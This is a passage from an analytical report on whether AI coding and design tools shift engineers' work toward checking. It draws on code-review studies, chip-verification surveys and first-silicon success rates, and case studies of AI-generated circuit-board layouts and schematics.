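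The most worrying figure is the increase in bug fixes. By April 2026, AI use had multiplied bug-fix pull requests per developer by an estimated 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The extra fixes might have been for old bugs that engineers finally had time to address, or for new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers did not have the company's issue tracker, which might have settled the question. Bhati cites some outside evidence for concern, a 2025 Google survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in which more AI use was associated with faster delivery but less stable software, though this correlation doesn't show that AI was the cause.

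The flat rates are good evidence against a flood of changes that broke things immediately, but much weaker evidence about slower faults. When the volume of changes triples, a constant share of bad ones still means three times as many, and users are affected by the number rather than the share.

### What reviewers report about their time

Newman and colleagues come closer to measuring hours, because they asked developers how much time they spend on review. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. The median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review, or 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week. The survey sampled people who had recently commented on code, so the figure for all programmers is probably lower. There is no earlier figure from the same company to compare it with. Still, most of these developers spend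 far less than full time reviewing each other's code.

Some 56% of them found it harder than before to keep up with the volume of reviews, while 22% found it easier. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. About a third of respondents had set aside more time for reviewing. Since more of them reported less thorough reviews than reported spending extra time, this looks more like overload than like Gans's focus mechanism.

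Seven in ten respondents also said they now concentrate more on higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. This shift is partly a benefit of automated tools, which clear away small faults first, and partly a response to authors who don't understand what they are submitting. Almost half of respondents (49%) said authors' failure to explain a change had become more common, while 26% said it had become less common. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

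Some parts of code review improved. Pull request descriptions now more often give the context a reviewer needs, and reviewers see the same mistakes repeated less often. Most respondents also said that AI had made their own reviewing better and faster. Yet those who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up, and if anything found it slightly harder. The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers use AI more, but the result still counts against the idea that AI review will clear the queue by itself.

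The remedy that respondents most often ranked among the most helpful was requiring authors to check their own work before requesting a review. This moves checking from the reviewer to the author, where it is harder to see. A programmer who spends the afternoon reading and testing an agent's code is doing verification, but the logs list her as the author. Bhati describes a Stanford collection of about 6,000 sessions with coding agents in which only 44% of the code the agents produced survived into users' commits. Review counts don't include the work of deciding what to keep.

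Authors also keep working on a change after sending it for review. At Google, this active work averaged about an hour per change before submission, according to a 2024 Google paper that Bhati cites. The figure excludes the reviewer's time and predates today's coding agents. If authors at the company with the doubling target also averaged an hour per change, each would have spent 21 hours a month on this work before and 44 after. Developers there worked only about one more day a month, so they must have spent less time on each change after sending it for review or less time on other work.

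*The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller survey of 415 software practitioners, recruited through open-source communities, about how AI had affected their productivity. Its title overstates its findings. Among frequent AI users, 84.3% said AI had not reduced the time they spent reviewing code, but this includes people whose reviewing time stayed the same, so it doesn't show that reviewing increased. When asked about the number of reviews, 25.1% of frequent users reported doing more, compared with 9.8% of the others. About three-quarters of frequent users therefore did not report an increase, and the difference between the groups may exist partly because people who choose to use AI often work in busier teams.

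### Maintainers who wrote less code

Most open-source projects depend on a few experienced maintainers, who review what everyone else sends in. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to these maintainers when GitHub released a preview of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, in June 2021. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. Among contributors to Microsoft-owned projects, they compared those who used the supported languages with those who used others, such as C and Java, before and after the release.

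Core contributors, the quarter who had been most active beforehand, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests afterwards and made 19% fewer commits. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. Changes also needed about 2.4% more rework after submission. The authors conclude that AI shifted work onto the experts.

The direction is plausible, but the increase in reviews looks too small to explain the drop in writing. If a maintainer spent 20 hours a week writing code and 10 reviewing it, and those hours changed in proportion to the counts, writing would fall by 3.8 hours and reviewing would rise by 0.65. Either each review took a lot longer or most of the lost writing had another cause, and a count of reviews can't show which. The researchers also couldn't see who was using Copilot. Their data end in July 2022, when the tool completed lines of code as people typed, so this is an early sign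 of a pattern that later studies describe more fully, not a measure of how agents affect maintainers now.

### Seventeen times the code, a third more releases

If review were holding software back, code would pile up before release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for such a backlog in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using the GitHub data behind Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on code and releases. They match each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and follow the effect through successive stages of production.

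With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and put out 1.3 times as many releases. (The eightfold rise in lines that Narayanan and Kapoor quote matches the figure for agents that a developer supervises, for which releases rose by 20%.)

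Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The crucial number is the *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. At zero they are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. The estimate is 0.25, which is stiffer than the 0.5 implied by Jones and Tonetti's two-task formula. Let *θ* be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its supply from the stage before rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.25 and human effort held fixed, an unlimited supply would multiply the stage's output by at most:

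(1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

If *θ* is 0.5, the limit is 1.26, so infinite code would increase output at the next stage by 26%, and the increase would be smaller by the time of a release.

The evidence doesn't establish that the missing human effort is review, although the authors often call it that. They chose the elasticity to fit the shrinking gains, so it can't independently show what caused them. Most of the shrinkage happens between lines of code and commits, before a colleague has anything to review, and some of it may just mean that AI writes longer code. Review could help explain the drop from 2.5 times the pull requests to 1.3 times the releases, but so could deciding what to release, which would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better.

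Part of the constraint may lie outside engineering. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. A developer who can't find users has little reason to issue another release, no matter how quickly someone could review it.

### What software shows about the four propositions

First attempts clearly take less human time than they used to, though early studies of realistic work had trouble detecting the saving. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity published up to 2025. Laboratory experiments found a large gain of 0.73 standard deviations, but the gains in companies (0.19) and open-source projects (0.01) were too small to distinguish from zero. Most of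 the studies timed whole tasks, which usually include some of the programmer's own checking, so the saving on drafting alone may have been larger. The company with the doubling target shows that newer tools, used heavily, can save human time, at least in fairly new code. Its monthly spending on its main AI tool also rose, from 42 dollars per developer to 856.

The evidence that first attempts need less skill is more indirect. Copilot's early preview raised output most among the least active contributors, and Demirer and colleagues also find larger effects for less active developers. At the company with the target, managers increased their output of pull requests by 86%, more than any group of engineers. But less active developers aren't necessarily less skilled, and many software managers used to be programmers. Reviewers at the multinational report that AI has made it easier to open a pull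 request without understanding it. Producing one that a reviewer will accept may still take nearly as much skill as before.

Checking probably takes a larger share of programmers' time, but nobody has shown this by timing their work. By April 2026, AI was writing about nine in ten of the company's pull requests. The engineer's remaining work is mostly explaining what to build, steering the agent and judging the result. Only some of that is checking, and the logs don't distinguish it from specification.

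The evidence on total checking hours is mixed. Some reviewers spend more time, and the company with the target almost certainly had more commented reviews in total at the end than at the beginning. But it did not have to expand human review in proportion to the extra code, because it reviewed each change less and let software do much of the rest. Whether its people spent more hours checking is unknown.

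Software makes that option unusually attractive. An agent can run a test suite, fail, repair its code and run the suite again unsupervised, so the version that reaches a person has often already passed several checks. In the earlier formula, many failed attempts take almost no human hours. The team can also reuse its tests on every later change.

Software is also quick to repair after release. If the shop's discount code works twice, an engineer can revert the change that afternoon, and the shop loses a little money. For faults like that, it can make sense to check lightly and fix what breaks. Light checking is much riskier for code that could leak customers' data or that controls a medical device, because reverting the change doesn't undo the harm.

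GitHub stores the time of every commit, comment and approval, which allowed researchers to reconstruct 28 months of a company's work. But an approval leaves the same entry whether the reviewer read carefully for an hour or spent ten seconds, so the entry doesn't show how thoroughly the code was checked.

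## Chip design: verification before and after AI tools

Chip design resembles software at the start and physical engineering at the end. Engineers describe a chip in code and test it by simulation, so an AI agent can get quick feedback, as it can from software tests. But engineers can't edit a chip's circuits after manufacture, and a missed fault can cost millions of dollars. Chips are therefore the best test of whether AI's effects on software engineering carry over to physical products. Surveys of chip engineers' checking work also began long before generative AI, so they provide a baseline.

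### From code to silicon

Suppose the smoke-alarm company wants a custom chip, and the specification requires the horn to sound after three high smoke readings in a row. An engineer writes that rule in a hardware description language such as SystemVerilog. The code looks like software, but it describes circuits, including what each small memory element should hold after each clock tick. Engineers call this description *RTL*, for register-transfer level.

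Other engineers write a *testbench*, a program that feeds inputs to a simulation of the chip and checks the outputs, often against a *reference model*, a trusted description of correct behaviour. The testbench can choose inputs at random, within limits. A person would think of testing a slow fire, but a random test might also cover a case they would miss, such as simulating a press of the hush button on the exact tick when the third high reading arrives.

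Engineers can't test everything. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion a second would need 585 years. Engineers instead measure *coverage*, which is how much of the design their tests have exercised. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests have run. Functional coverage is the share of a written list of situations that the tests have reached, such as "hush pressed while the battery is low". A team can reach 100% coverage and still miss a fault in a situation that nobody listed.

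Engineers can check some rules with *formal property checking*, in which software proves that they hold for every possible input. In *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*, Harry Foster (2020) writes that this has historically needed specialists, though newer automatic tools handle some narrow questions. He also describes emulation and prototyping, in which engineers run a large design on special hardware because ordinary simulation is too slow to test it with its software.

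Next, engineers use software to turn the RTL into logic gates and arrange the gates and wires on the chip. They check that signals arrive on time and that every part gets enough power. Some faults are hard to see before this stage. If the sensor circuit and the processor run on separate clocks, a signal may change just as the other side reads it and briefly be neither a 0 nor a 1. Simulating the RTL can't reproduce this, so engineers need either a model of the gates that includes their timing, which often comes late in the project, or a specialised tool that looks for risky connections in the RTL. In the 2020 survey, 88% of custom-chip designs had at least two independent clocks.

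### The price of a missed fault

At tape-out, the company releases the finished layout to the factory, which makes *masks*, the patterned plates used to print circuits onto silicon. If engineers later find a fault that software can't work around, the company has to correct the design and pay to have the chip made again (a respin). In Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, chief verification scientist Foster puts a set of masks for an advanced 3-nanometre chip at tens of millions of dollars. In the industry's technology roadmap, ITRS (2003), the masks and the probe card (a tool for testing finished chips) together cost about $1 million.

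If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, a team of 20 verification engineers costs $5 million a year. When a set of masks costs $20 million, that team would pay for itself in a year by lowering the chance of one respin by 25 percentage points, even before counting lost sales. At the 2003 price, savings on masks alone could not have covered the team's cost.

Respins also take time. According to a later edition of the ITRS roadmap, manufacturing takes weeks and is fairly predictable, while design and verification take months or years and are less predictable. In a respin, finding and fixing the fault may therefore take longer than making the new chip.

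Engineers describe the circuits of programmable chips, or FPGAs, in much the same way as those of custom chips, but they can reconfigure an FPGA after manufacture, so correcting a mistake doesn't require new masks. In Siemens' *Part 5* (2013), a post on the 2012 survey, Foster reports that many FPGA teams spent less of their time on verification than custom-chip teams did, and that many had no verification engineers at all. Their traditional strategy was to get the design into the lab quickly and debug it there. FPGA designs also tended to be simpler, so the cost of mistakes can't explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that how much a team checks depends on the cost of a failure as well as on how fast the team can draft.

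### Half the engineers were already checking

The Siemens surveys, most of which the Wilson Research Group carried out, go back to 2007, when the average custom-chip project spent 49% of its time on verification. The figure rose to 56% in 2010 and stayed there in 2012. *Trends in Functional Verification* (Foster, 2017) gives 56% for 2014 and 55% for 2016, and Siemens' *Part 8* (2019) gives 53% for 2018.

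Staffing changed much more. Between 2007 and 2012, the average peak number of verification engineers on a project rose by 75%, while the number of designers barely grew. By 2012 the two groups were the same size. Designers also did more checking themselves. In Siemens' *Part 6*, Foster says the time they spent on verification had risen by 15% since 2007, while their design time had fallen by about 13%. Those changes imply that verification rose from about 46% to about 53% of a designer's time. Siemens' *Part 8* puts that share at 49% in the 2022 survey.

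Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of labour:

| | 2007 | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification engineers per designer | about 0.6 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Designers' time spent on verification | about 46% | about 53% | 49% |
| Estimated share of both groups' labour spent on verification | about two-thirds | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

This leaves out the people who do the layout or write the chip's software, and it assumes that verification engineers only do verification and that peak team sizes reflect the whole project. If those assumptions hold and projects did not get shorter, verification hours per project rose by more than 40% between 2007 and 2012. Checking therefore took a larger share of the work and more hours, as the third and fourth propositions predict, a decade before generative AI tools spread.

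Chips kept growing at the pace of Moore's law, with the number of transistors doubling about every two years, but companies needed few extra designers. Foster credits this partly to automation and partly to the reuse of ready-made blocks of circuitry. Designers could produce far more circuitry per hour, and companies hired verification engineers to check it. People now expect AI to shift work toward checking for a similar reason.

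That hiring boom largely ended after 2014. The number of verification engineers per project grew by 12.6% a year from 2007 to 2014, reaching about 2.3 times the 2007 figure, but by 2022 it was still only about 2.5 times that figure. According to Foster, companies had to adopt more mature verification methods to cope with growing complexity. Automated checks seem to have kept a queue of checking work from building up, because chips kept getting more complex while verification teams barely grew.

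The ratio of verification engineers to designers varies widely by type of project. Processor projects often had five verification engineers for every designer, while automotive projects were only approaching one to one in 2022, according to Siemens (2022). Design & Reuse's *Power sensitive 65nm designs increase the need for transistor level verification* cites a 2006 roadmap in which verification engineers already outnumbered designers by two or three to one on many projects. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's much lower average for 2007, unless those projects were unusually large or complex, but it suggests that the shift was well under way before the surveys began.

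Reuse can also reduce verification time, an advantage that AI drafting may lack. Foster found that projects built mostly from already verified blocks spent very little time on verification, while projects with many new blocks spent a lot. A block that AI writes from scratch may be as quick to obtain as a ready-made one, but it has no history of tests or use in earlier chips, so it has to be checked as a new block.

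People in the industry often say that 70% of a chip project's effort goes into verification. In 2013 Foster wrote that he could find no credible source for the figure. He avoided asking engineers about it directly because they had read it so often that they would repeat it. He has since written that 60–70% of engineering effort "belongs" in verification, and that his survey data support this. The rough estimate above is slightly higher, but his figure is partly a recommendation, as the word "belongs" suggests, and it comes from a company that sells verification tools.

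### Widespread AI, but the same share of time

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that verification takes roughly half of project time, close to the 2007 and 2018 figures. The survey had 604 participants, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on programmable ones. If AI had halved design time and left checking time unchanged, a project that used to divide its time equally would now spend two-thirds of it on checking, but the average shows no rise near that size.

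AI use is nonetheless common. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using AI beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% say it is broadly integrated into their verification work. The leading uses are finding the causes of failures, writing tests and analysing coverage. The most commonly reported benefits are better productivity and faster debugging. The main obstacles, which do not include cost, are connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data and trusting or explaining the results.

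The leading uses are all checking tasks, so AI may be saving time on checking as well as on design. That could explain why the share has not moved. Debugging is an obvious target because it took 44% of verification engineers' time in 2018, more than any other activity. Halving it would free more than a fifth of their time. But the survey was about verification, so it doesn't show whether designers use AI as heavily.

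AI may also have changed very little so far. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning and optimization methods, so a team that has tuned its test runs with the same software since 2019 could count as a user. The 82.8% is therefore weak evidence of how many teams use an AI agent to write RTL.

Project time is also a poor measure of how much checking a design needs. If a chip must tape out in March, the team stops checking in March, whether or not it has finished. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, as saying his staff routinely find faults in error handling within two or three weeks of joining a project because the designers had run out of time. A steady 50% share of project time could therefore mean that engineers are keeping up with the work or checking less thoroughly than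 they should.

There is less evidence on staffing. The one-to-one average from 2022 predates the wide spread of generative AI. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports a 2024 ratio of five to one in some demanding kinds of chip, which is no higher than Foster reported for processors in 2020. That gives no sign of a surge in verification staff, but it doesn't show what happened on an average project.

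### Why fewer chips work the first time

In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of custom-chip respondents reported *first-silicon success*, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that a chip can go into production from its first manufactured version. The figure stayed between 30% and 33% from 2010 to 2020, apart from a dip to 26% in 2018, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. It fell to 24% in 2022.

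The first part of that decline came too early for generative AI to be a likely cause. The next part is hard to interpret because the way Siemens recruited participants changed. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that participants came from industry mailing lists until 2022 and from a commercial sample provider, which screened them for relevant experience, from 2024. Some of the fall from 24% to 14% may therefore reflect different people answering. (Siemens' accounts conflict here, since Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says that year's sample came from industry lists.)

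The fall from 14.4% to 5% doesn't have that problem, and it is probably too large to be due to chance. But 5% of 320 people is only 16, and an unusually large number of participants skipped certain questions in 2024. The 2026 survey also drew heavily on people who design processors and AI accelerators (chips specialised for running AI models), which are among the hardest chips to verify.

Foster rejects any single explanation, and several causes seem plausible. One is that engineers can check every part of a chip and still miss how the parts behave together. His *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026) describes chips that reach full coverage, pass their formal checks and run their software in emulation, but then fail under real operating conditions. In the smoke alarm, the horn circuit and the power-saving software might each meet their requirements,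 but the software could put the sensor to sleep between the second and third high readings.

Changing requirements also cause respins. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens, told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of respins in the 2024 survey came from design errors due to changes in the specification. Faster drafting doesn't prevent these changes, and may lead to more of them if managers come to think late changes are easy.

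Foster also points to carmakers, cloud-computing firms and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. These companies hire good engineers, but they lack an established chip maker's experience in judging which rare cases ruin projects and when a design is ready to sign off. Foster says many of them underestimate verification and treat it as overhead. Those from a software background may be used to releasing early and patching later. His account is plausible, but it comes in a post that ends by promoting Siemens' verification products.

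Companies are also designing more chips, according to Matt Graham of Cadence, another chip-software company. He says that even firms outside consumer electronics have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, and that nobody is hiring enough people to handle that many. If he is right, verification engineers have several times as many designs to check, even though the share of time spent checking each one hasn't changed.

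Some failures are also planned. Companies that build leading-edge chips for their own use often budget for a respin, and Schirrmeister says some large chip makers plan for as many as four. For these companies, the first version is partly a test, and manufacturing it may be the quickest way to find certain faults. A low rate of first-silicon success is therefore partly a choice and doesn't simply measure how well engineers check their designs.

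Siemens has a commercial interest in alarming results, since it sells AI agents for verification as a remedy. Flaherty reports in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* that a Siemens executive called the 2024 figure "astonishing and shocking". Foster's interpretation is more careful, and the surveys' older findings, such as the end of the hiring boom, don't obviously help Siemens sell anything.

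### Engineers who trusted the checks

In *Controlling Context* (2025), Moss, Watkins and colleagues asked 17 engineers at a large chip maker how they decide whether to rely on AI's work, which the surveys don't cover. Ten worked in hardware and seven in software. All were heavy users of the company's internal chatbots, which had produced more than 500,000 tokens (word fragments) for each of them in the previous 30 days.

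The Intel researchers expected accuracy to be the engineers' main worry. Seven engineers commented on accuracy, and one called it critical, but none saw it as a reason to avoid the tools. To catch AI errors, they relied on the checks their teams already used on everybody's work, including code review and small automated tests.

But the engineers also limited what they asked for so that the checks would keep working. They mostly thought it inappropriate to have AI generate large sections of code or whole applications. One hardware engineer got good results with 10 to 20 lines at a time, but with 100 lines the tool could start "going off the rails". Another pasted in small functions so that he could test each one. In terms of the earlier formula, they gave up some of the saving in *g* to keep *v* low.

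They had more trouble getting the tools to account for the context of a task. Eleven described problems with how the tools processed documents, such as taking an answer from the wrong cell of a table or from a footnote instead of the main text. Nine said the answers were too generic to use. Others reported trouble with the company's own terminology or with simple conversions between number systems. The engineers responded by splitting up tasks, rewording requests and spelling out background that a colleague would already know. Much of this is closer to specification than to checking, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the work moves toward deciding and explaining what to build. Moss and colleagues argue that any claim about productivity should count the time this takes.

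These interviews can't show how common such confidence is. Engineers who found the tools too inaccurate were unlikely to become heavy users, and the chatbots were only about six months old. Summarizing meetings and looking things up, which pose little risk to a chip, were among the most common uses. The engineers also had advanced degrees and considerable experience, and eight of the 17 doubted that a novice would spot the tools' errors. Their doubts are evidence against the idea that first attempts now need less skill, at least when the same person has to request and judge them.

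### A shift that AI did not start

The best explanation of this evidence is that chip design had shifted toward checking long before AI tools arrived. Reuse and automation made circuitry much cheaper to design, companies built large verification teams, and by 2012 there was one verification engineer for every designer. There is no good evidence that AI has since increased the share of engineers' work spent on checking, and verification's share of project time has hardly changed. The data on human hours are too limited to rule out a smaller effect in either direction.

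AI may be adding to verification work more through the chips customers want than through the tools engineers use to design them. Foster says the workloads that run on AI accelerators make a chip's behaviour so hard to predict that engineers don't always know how to define correct behaviour. They would face this problem even without AI design tools.

The earlier shift also limits how much labour AI drafting can save. If verification takes three-quarters of the combined labour of designers and verification engineers, making design instantaneous would save at most a quarter of that labour, while halving verification would save about three-eighths. Chip companies therefore have more to gain from AI that helps with checking, which is how participants in the 2026 survey report using it.

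## Circuit boards: an AI layout and the hours people still spent

A faulty circuit board costs far less to replace than a faulty chip, but engineers can't fix either one with a software update. A board respin typically costs tens of thousands of dollars and delays the project by weeks or months, according to *DRCY* (2026), by Dumont, Herbert and colleagues at AllSpice, which sells software for reviewing board designs. AI tools now attempt both main steps of board design, and a company has published how many hours its engineer still spent on one of them.

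### From a product brief to first power-up

A brief for the smoke alarm might specify a ten-year battery, a loud horn and a hush button. An engineer chooses the parts and draws a *schematic*, a diagram of how their pins (metal terminals) connect. The schematic shows that the sensor's output goes to a particular pin of the processor, but not where either part sits on the board. The engineer works from *datasheets*, in which manufacturers explain what each pin does, what voltages it can take and which other parts it needs around it. A datasheet can run to more than 100 pages, and a moderately complex board has hundreds of components.

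The *layout* is the physical arrangement of parts and copper. A specialist places the parts and draws copper tracks between their pins, usually on several layers joined by small metal-lined holes called *vias*. Tracks on the same layer can't cross, heavy currents need wide copper, and signals that must arrive together need tracks of matching length. Laying out a moderately complex board takes four to eight weeks, according to VentureBeat.

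Engineers run an *electrical rule check* on the schematic, which catches faults such as unconnected pins, and a *design rule check* on the layout, which catches faults such as tracks too close together for the factory to make. Neither check can show that the circuit does its job. In an example from Dumont and colleagues, an electrical rule check can confirm that a processor's reset pin connects to something, but not that it connects to the reset circuit specified in the datasheet.

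After colleagues review the design, a factory makes the bare board and solders on the parts. Engineers then switch the board on for the first time, watch for short circuits, load the software and try each function in turn.

### Project Speedrun

Quilter, a Los Angeles start-up, sells AI that lays out circuit boards. In late 2025 it announced that the AI had laid out a working Linux computer with 843 components and 5,141 pins on two boards. A small, dense module carries the processor and memory, and a baseboard carries the network, audio, camera and display connections. Professional designers quoted 428 hours to lay out both by hand. According to Quilter's *Project Speedrun*, one engineer needed 38.5 hours to clean up the AI's layout.

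| | Quoted hours, manual layout | Cleanup hours after AI layout | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard | 238 | 12 | about 20 |
| Module | 190 | 26.5 | about 7 |
| Both boards | 428 | 38.5 | about 11 |

The computer worked at first power-up. Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that the memory ran at full speed and that the machine handled camera input, high-definition video and network traffic at the same time without resetting. Several copies behaved alike. The memory result is good evidence that the layout was sound, because fast memory is very sensitive to poorly matched tracks.

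The 11-fold saving is less certain, because the comparison leaves out some of the human work. NXP, which makes the processor, publishes a complete design for this computer, and Quilter kept its schematic unchanged. Quilter's *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) explains that the company wanted to test only the layout, so that any failure would come from the layout. An engineer also had to convert the design files, mark the connections that carry heavy currents or fast signals, fix the connectors in place and arrange the floor plan. Quilter's blog series describes the 38.5 hours as cleanup, which would exclude this preparation, but its *Design Files* page calls them "end-to-end".

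People did even more of the work on the module. According to Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025), they copied the position of every part from the original design and drew by hand some of the most delicate tracks, which lead out from under the densest chips. Even with this help, early runs completed only 60–70% of the connections. Quilter's developers improved the tool between nightly runs until it reached 98.7%. A customer wouldn't have to repeat that development work, but a tool tuned on one board may perform worse on the next.

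Nobody timed a person laying out the same boards. The quotations may include a margin for revisions, and a person who copied NXP's placement would also have finished the module sooner. The saving is probably still large. If manual layout really took half the quoted time, and preparation took another 40 hours, people would have spent 78.5 hours instead of 214, nearly two-thirds less.

The successful first boot should also be interpreted with care. Quilter (2025) says its engineers had already built both boards from the human design, so they knew that the circuit worked, that the file conversion and purchased parts were sound, and how to load the software. VentureBeat cites Quilter research in which only about 10% of first board versions work, but that figure presumably includes boards with new and faulty schematics.

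A board that boots is also still far from fully qualified. Quilter lists what its engineers still had to test, including heat, radio interference, the expansion link, the safety margin on fast signals, long-term reliability and variation across larger batches. Radio interference, for example, could make a smoke alarm reset whenever somebody used a phone nearby, even if its board worked perfectly on the bench.

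Quilter's chief executive, Sergiy Nesterenko, told VentureBeat that the tool could handle boards with up to about 10,000 pins and signals up to about 10 gigahertz. He also said that on some boards it wouldn't get far enough to make the cleanup worthwhile. In a guide to comparing layout tools, Quilter warns that "a result on one board is evidence for that board".

### Were the 38.5 hours checking?

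After the AI's attempt, the engineers spent most of their hours on ordinary layout work rather than checking. Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) lists the three main jobs as enlarging the copper areas that carry power, adjusting track lengths and widening heavy-current connections. On the baseboard, the engineers moved an inductor right beside the converter it serves, then had to shift several neighbouring parts to make room. Finding out what needed changing must have taken some of the time, and VentureBeat's description of the cleanup includes reviewing the AI's output, but Quilter doesn't say how the hours divide.

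Adjusting track lengths took a significant part of the time because the tool's length-matching software ignored the time a signal takes to pass through vias. The tracks matched when the software measured them, but several no longer did once the engineers included the vias, and the engineers had to rebalance them by hand. Running the same software again would not have found the problem.

Other changes may have been unnecessary. The engineers enlarged some copper areas for their own "comfort", and Quilter doesn't report testing the boards without the cleanup. It has published the files from before and after the cleanup, so other engineers can judge how much of the work was needed.

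Most of the 38.5 hours belong to *g* in the earlier formula, because they went into finishing an attempt. Speedrun is strong evidence that a layout can now take much less human time, but it offers little evidence on whether checking takes more. Checking's share of the total would rise even if its hours stayed the same. If review and first power-up take 60 hours whoever does the layout, they make up 12% of the total with the quoted manual layout and 61% with the AI's. The uncounted preparation is closer to specification, which slightly supports the rival view that effort moves there.

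### Seventy minutes of memory

The layout tool started from a schematic that NXP had already proved. A tool that generates schematics has to start from a brief, which may leave important questions open. Electronic Specifier's *AI schematic generation shifts the engineering bottleneck to verification* gives the example of a brief for a compact, battery-powered audio recorder that must capture speech continuously, support "real-time transcription", store audio and synchronise with a phone. The generated circuit looks reasonable, with a charger, a processor with a Bluetooth radio, a digital microphone and a 1-gigabit memory chip.

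That memory holds 134,217,728 bytes. Uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples a second and 2 bytes a sample takes 32,000 bytes a second, so the memory fills in about 70 minutes, or sooner because the file system also uses some of the space. This is enough for most interviews, but recording an eight-hour working day would take nearly seven times as much memory. The recorder could instead compress the sound to a seventh of its size, but the extra processing would use battery power, and a larger battery might not fit in the case.

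Whether 70 minutes is enough also depends on where the transcription happens. If the recorder streams audio to a phone, the memory may only have to cover times when the phone is out of range. If the recorder does the transcription itself, it needs more processing power and a different energy budget. The brief doesn't settle this question, and an electrical rule check can't detect a memory shortage, because every pin can still be properly connected.

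An engineer drawing this circuit by hand would have had to choose the memory chip, and would probably have asked how long the recorder needed to run. With a generated schematic, somebody has to notice that the AI has already chosen one. The decision then comes after the draft, where it looks like checking, or nobody makes it. Much of this work is validation, because the reviewer has to find out what the customer wants. Electronic Specifier's example explains well how effort could shift, but it doesn't measure anyone's time.

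### How often generated schematics are right

Unlike Quilter's quotations, the times in *SchGen* (2026) were measured. In two case studies, people using an AI schematic generator designed boards in 15 and 24 minutes, while experts working by hand averaged 82 and 128 minutes on comparable designs, a saving of more than 80%. The researchers then had the AI-assisted boards made and tested them. But there were only two cases, with three people in each group, and both designs were small enough for an expert to finish in about two hours.

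Reported success rates vary widely. *pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a correct schematic on the first try 90% of the time across 20 tasks, and 72% of the time on the hard ones. In *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026), the best model passed only 8.15% of 300 tasks. *pcbGPT* compared each result with a reference design and let its AI use tools to find parts and repair its own errors. *HWE-Bench* took its tasks from real projects and checked each result against electrical rules and then in a circuit simulator. The two papers also used different models, and newer ones may do better on both tests. Neither figure can be used directly as *p*, the chance that a company's own reviewers would accept the design.

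Results within a single test are easier to compare. Han (2026) reports that one model passed 92% of tasks involving power stages, a common type of sub-circuit, but only 52% of those that required integrating a whole system. A company that uses AI for standard sub-circuits and has an engineer connect them would therefore avoid many of the failures. The *SchGen* users did roughly this when they divided each device into blocks, generated the blocks separately and merged them.

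### Asking AI to review the schematic

AI can also do some of the checking. The AllSpice system that Dumont and colleagues describe divides a schematic into groups of related parts, finds their datasheets and checks the connections against them pin by pin. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, the system analyses each group several times and gives more weight to findings that recur. It takes less than 20 minutes to check a ten-page schematic. Dumont and colleagues say that several large companies use the system, but they don't report how many faults it misses or how many of its warnings are false.

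The board-design company Diode tried its AI reviewer on a public challenge from comma.ai, which had planted faults in a board and its software. Nasheed Ur Rehman, who works for Diode, writes that the reviewer found 22 bugs and won the $1,000 prize. He had tried the challenge himself as a student and found that he was "reconstructing the intent of the engineer who designed it". Some of that intent, such as an assumption that a connector will match a particular cable, is missing from the design files.

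A board full of planted faults is a poor test of false alarms, which matter more on ordinary boards. Suppose a board has 1,000 connections, three of them wrong, and an AI reviewer flags all three along with 5% of the correct ones. An engineer then has about 53 warnings to investigate, which takes nearly nine hours at ten minutes each. Ur Rehman acknowledges the danger, writing that a bad AI reviewer is worse than none because somebody has to "review the review". *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of chip code rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs.

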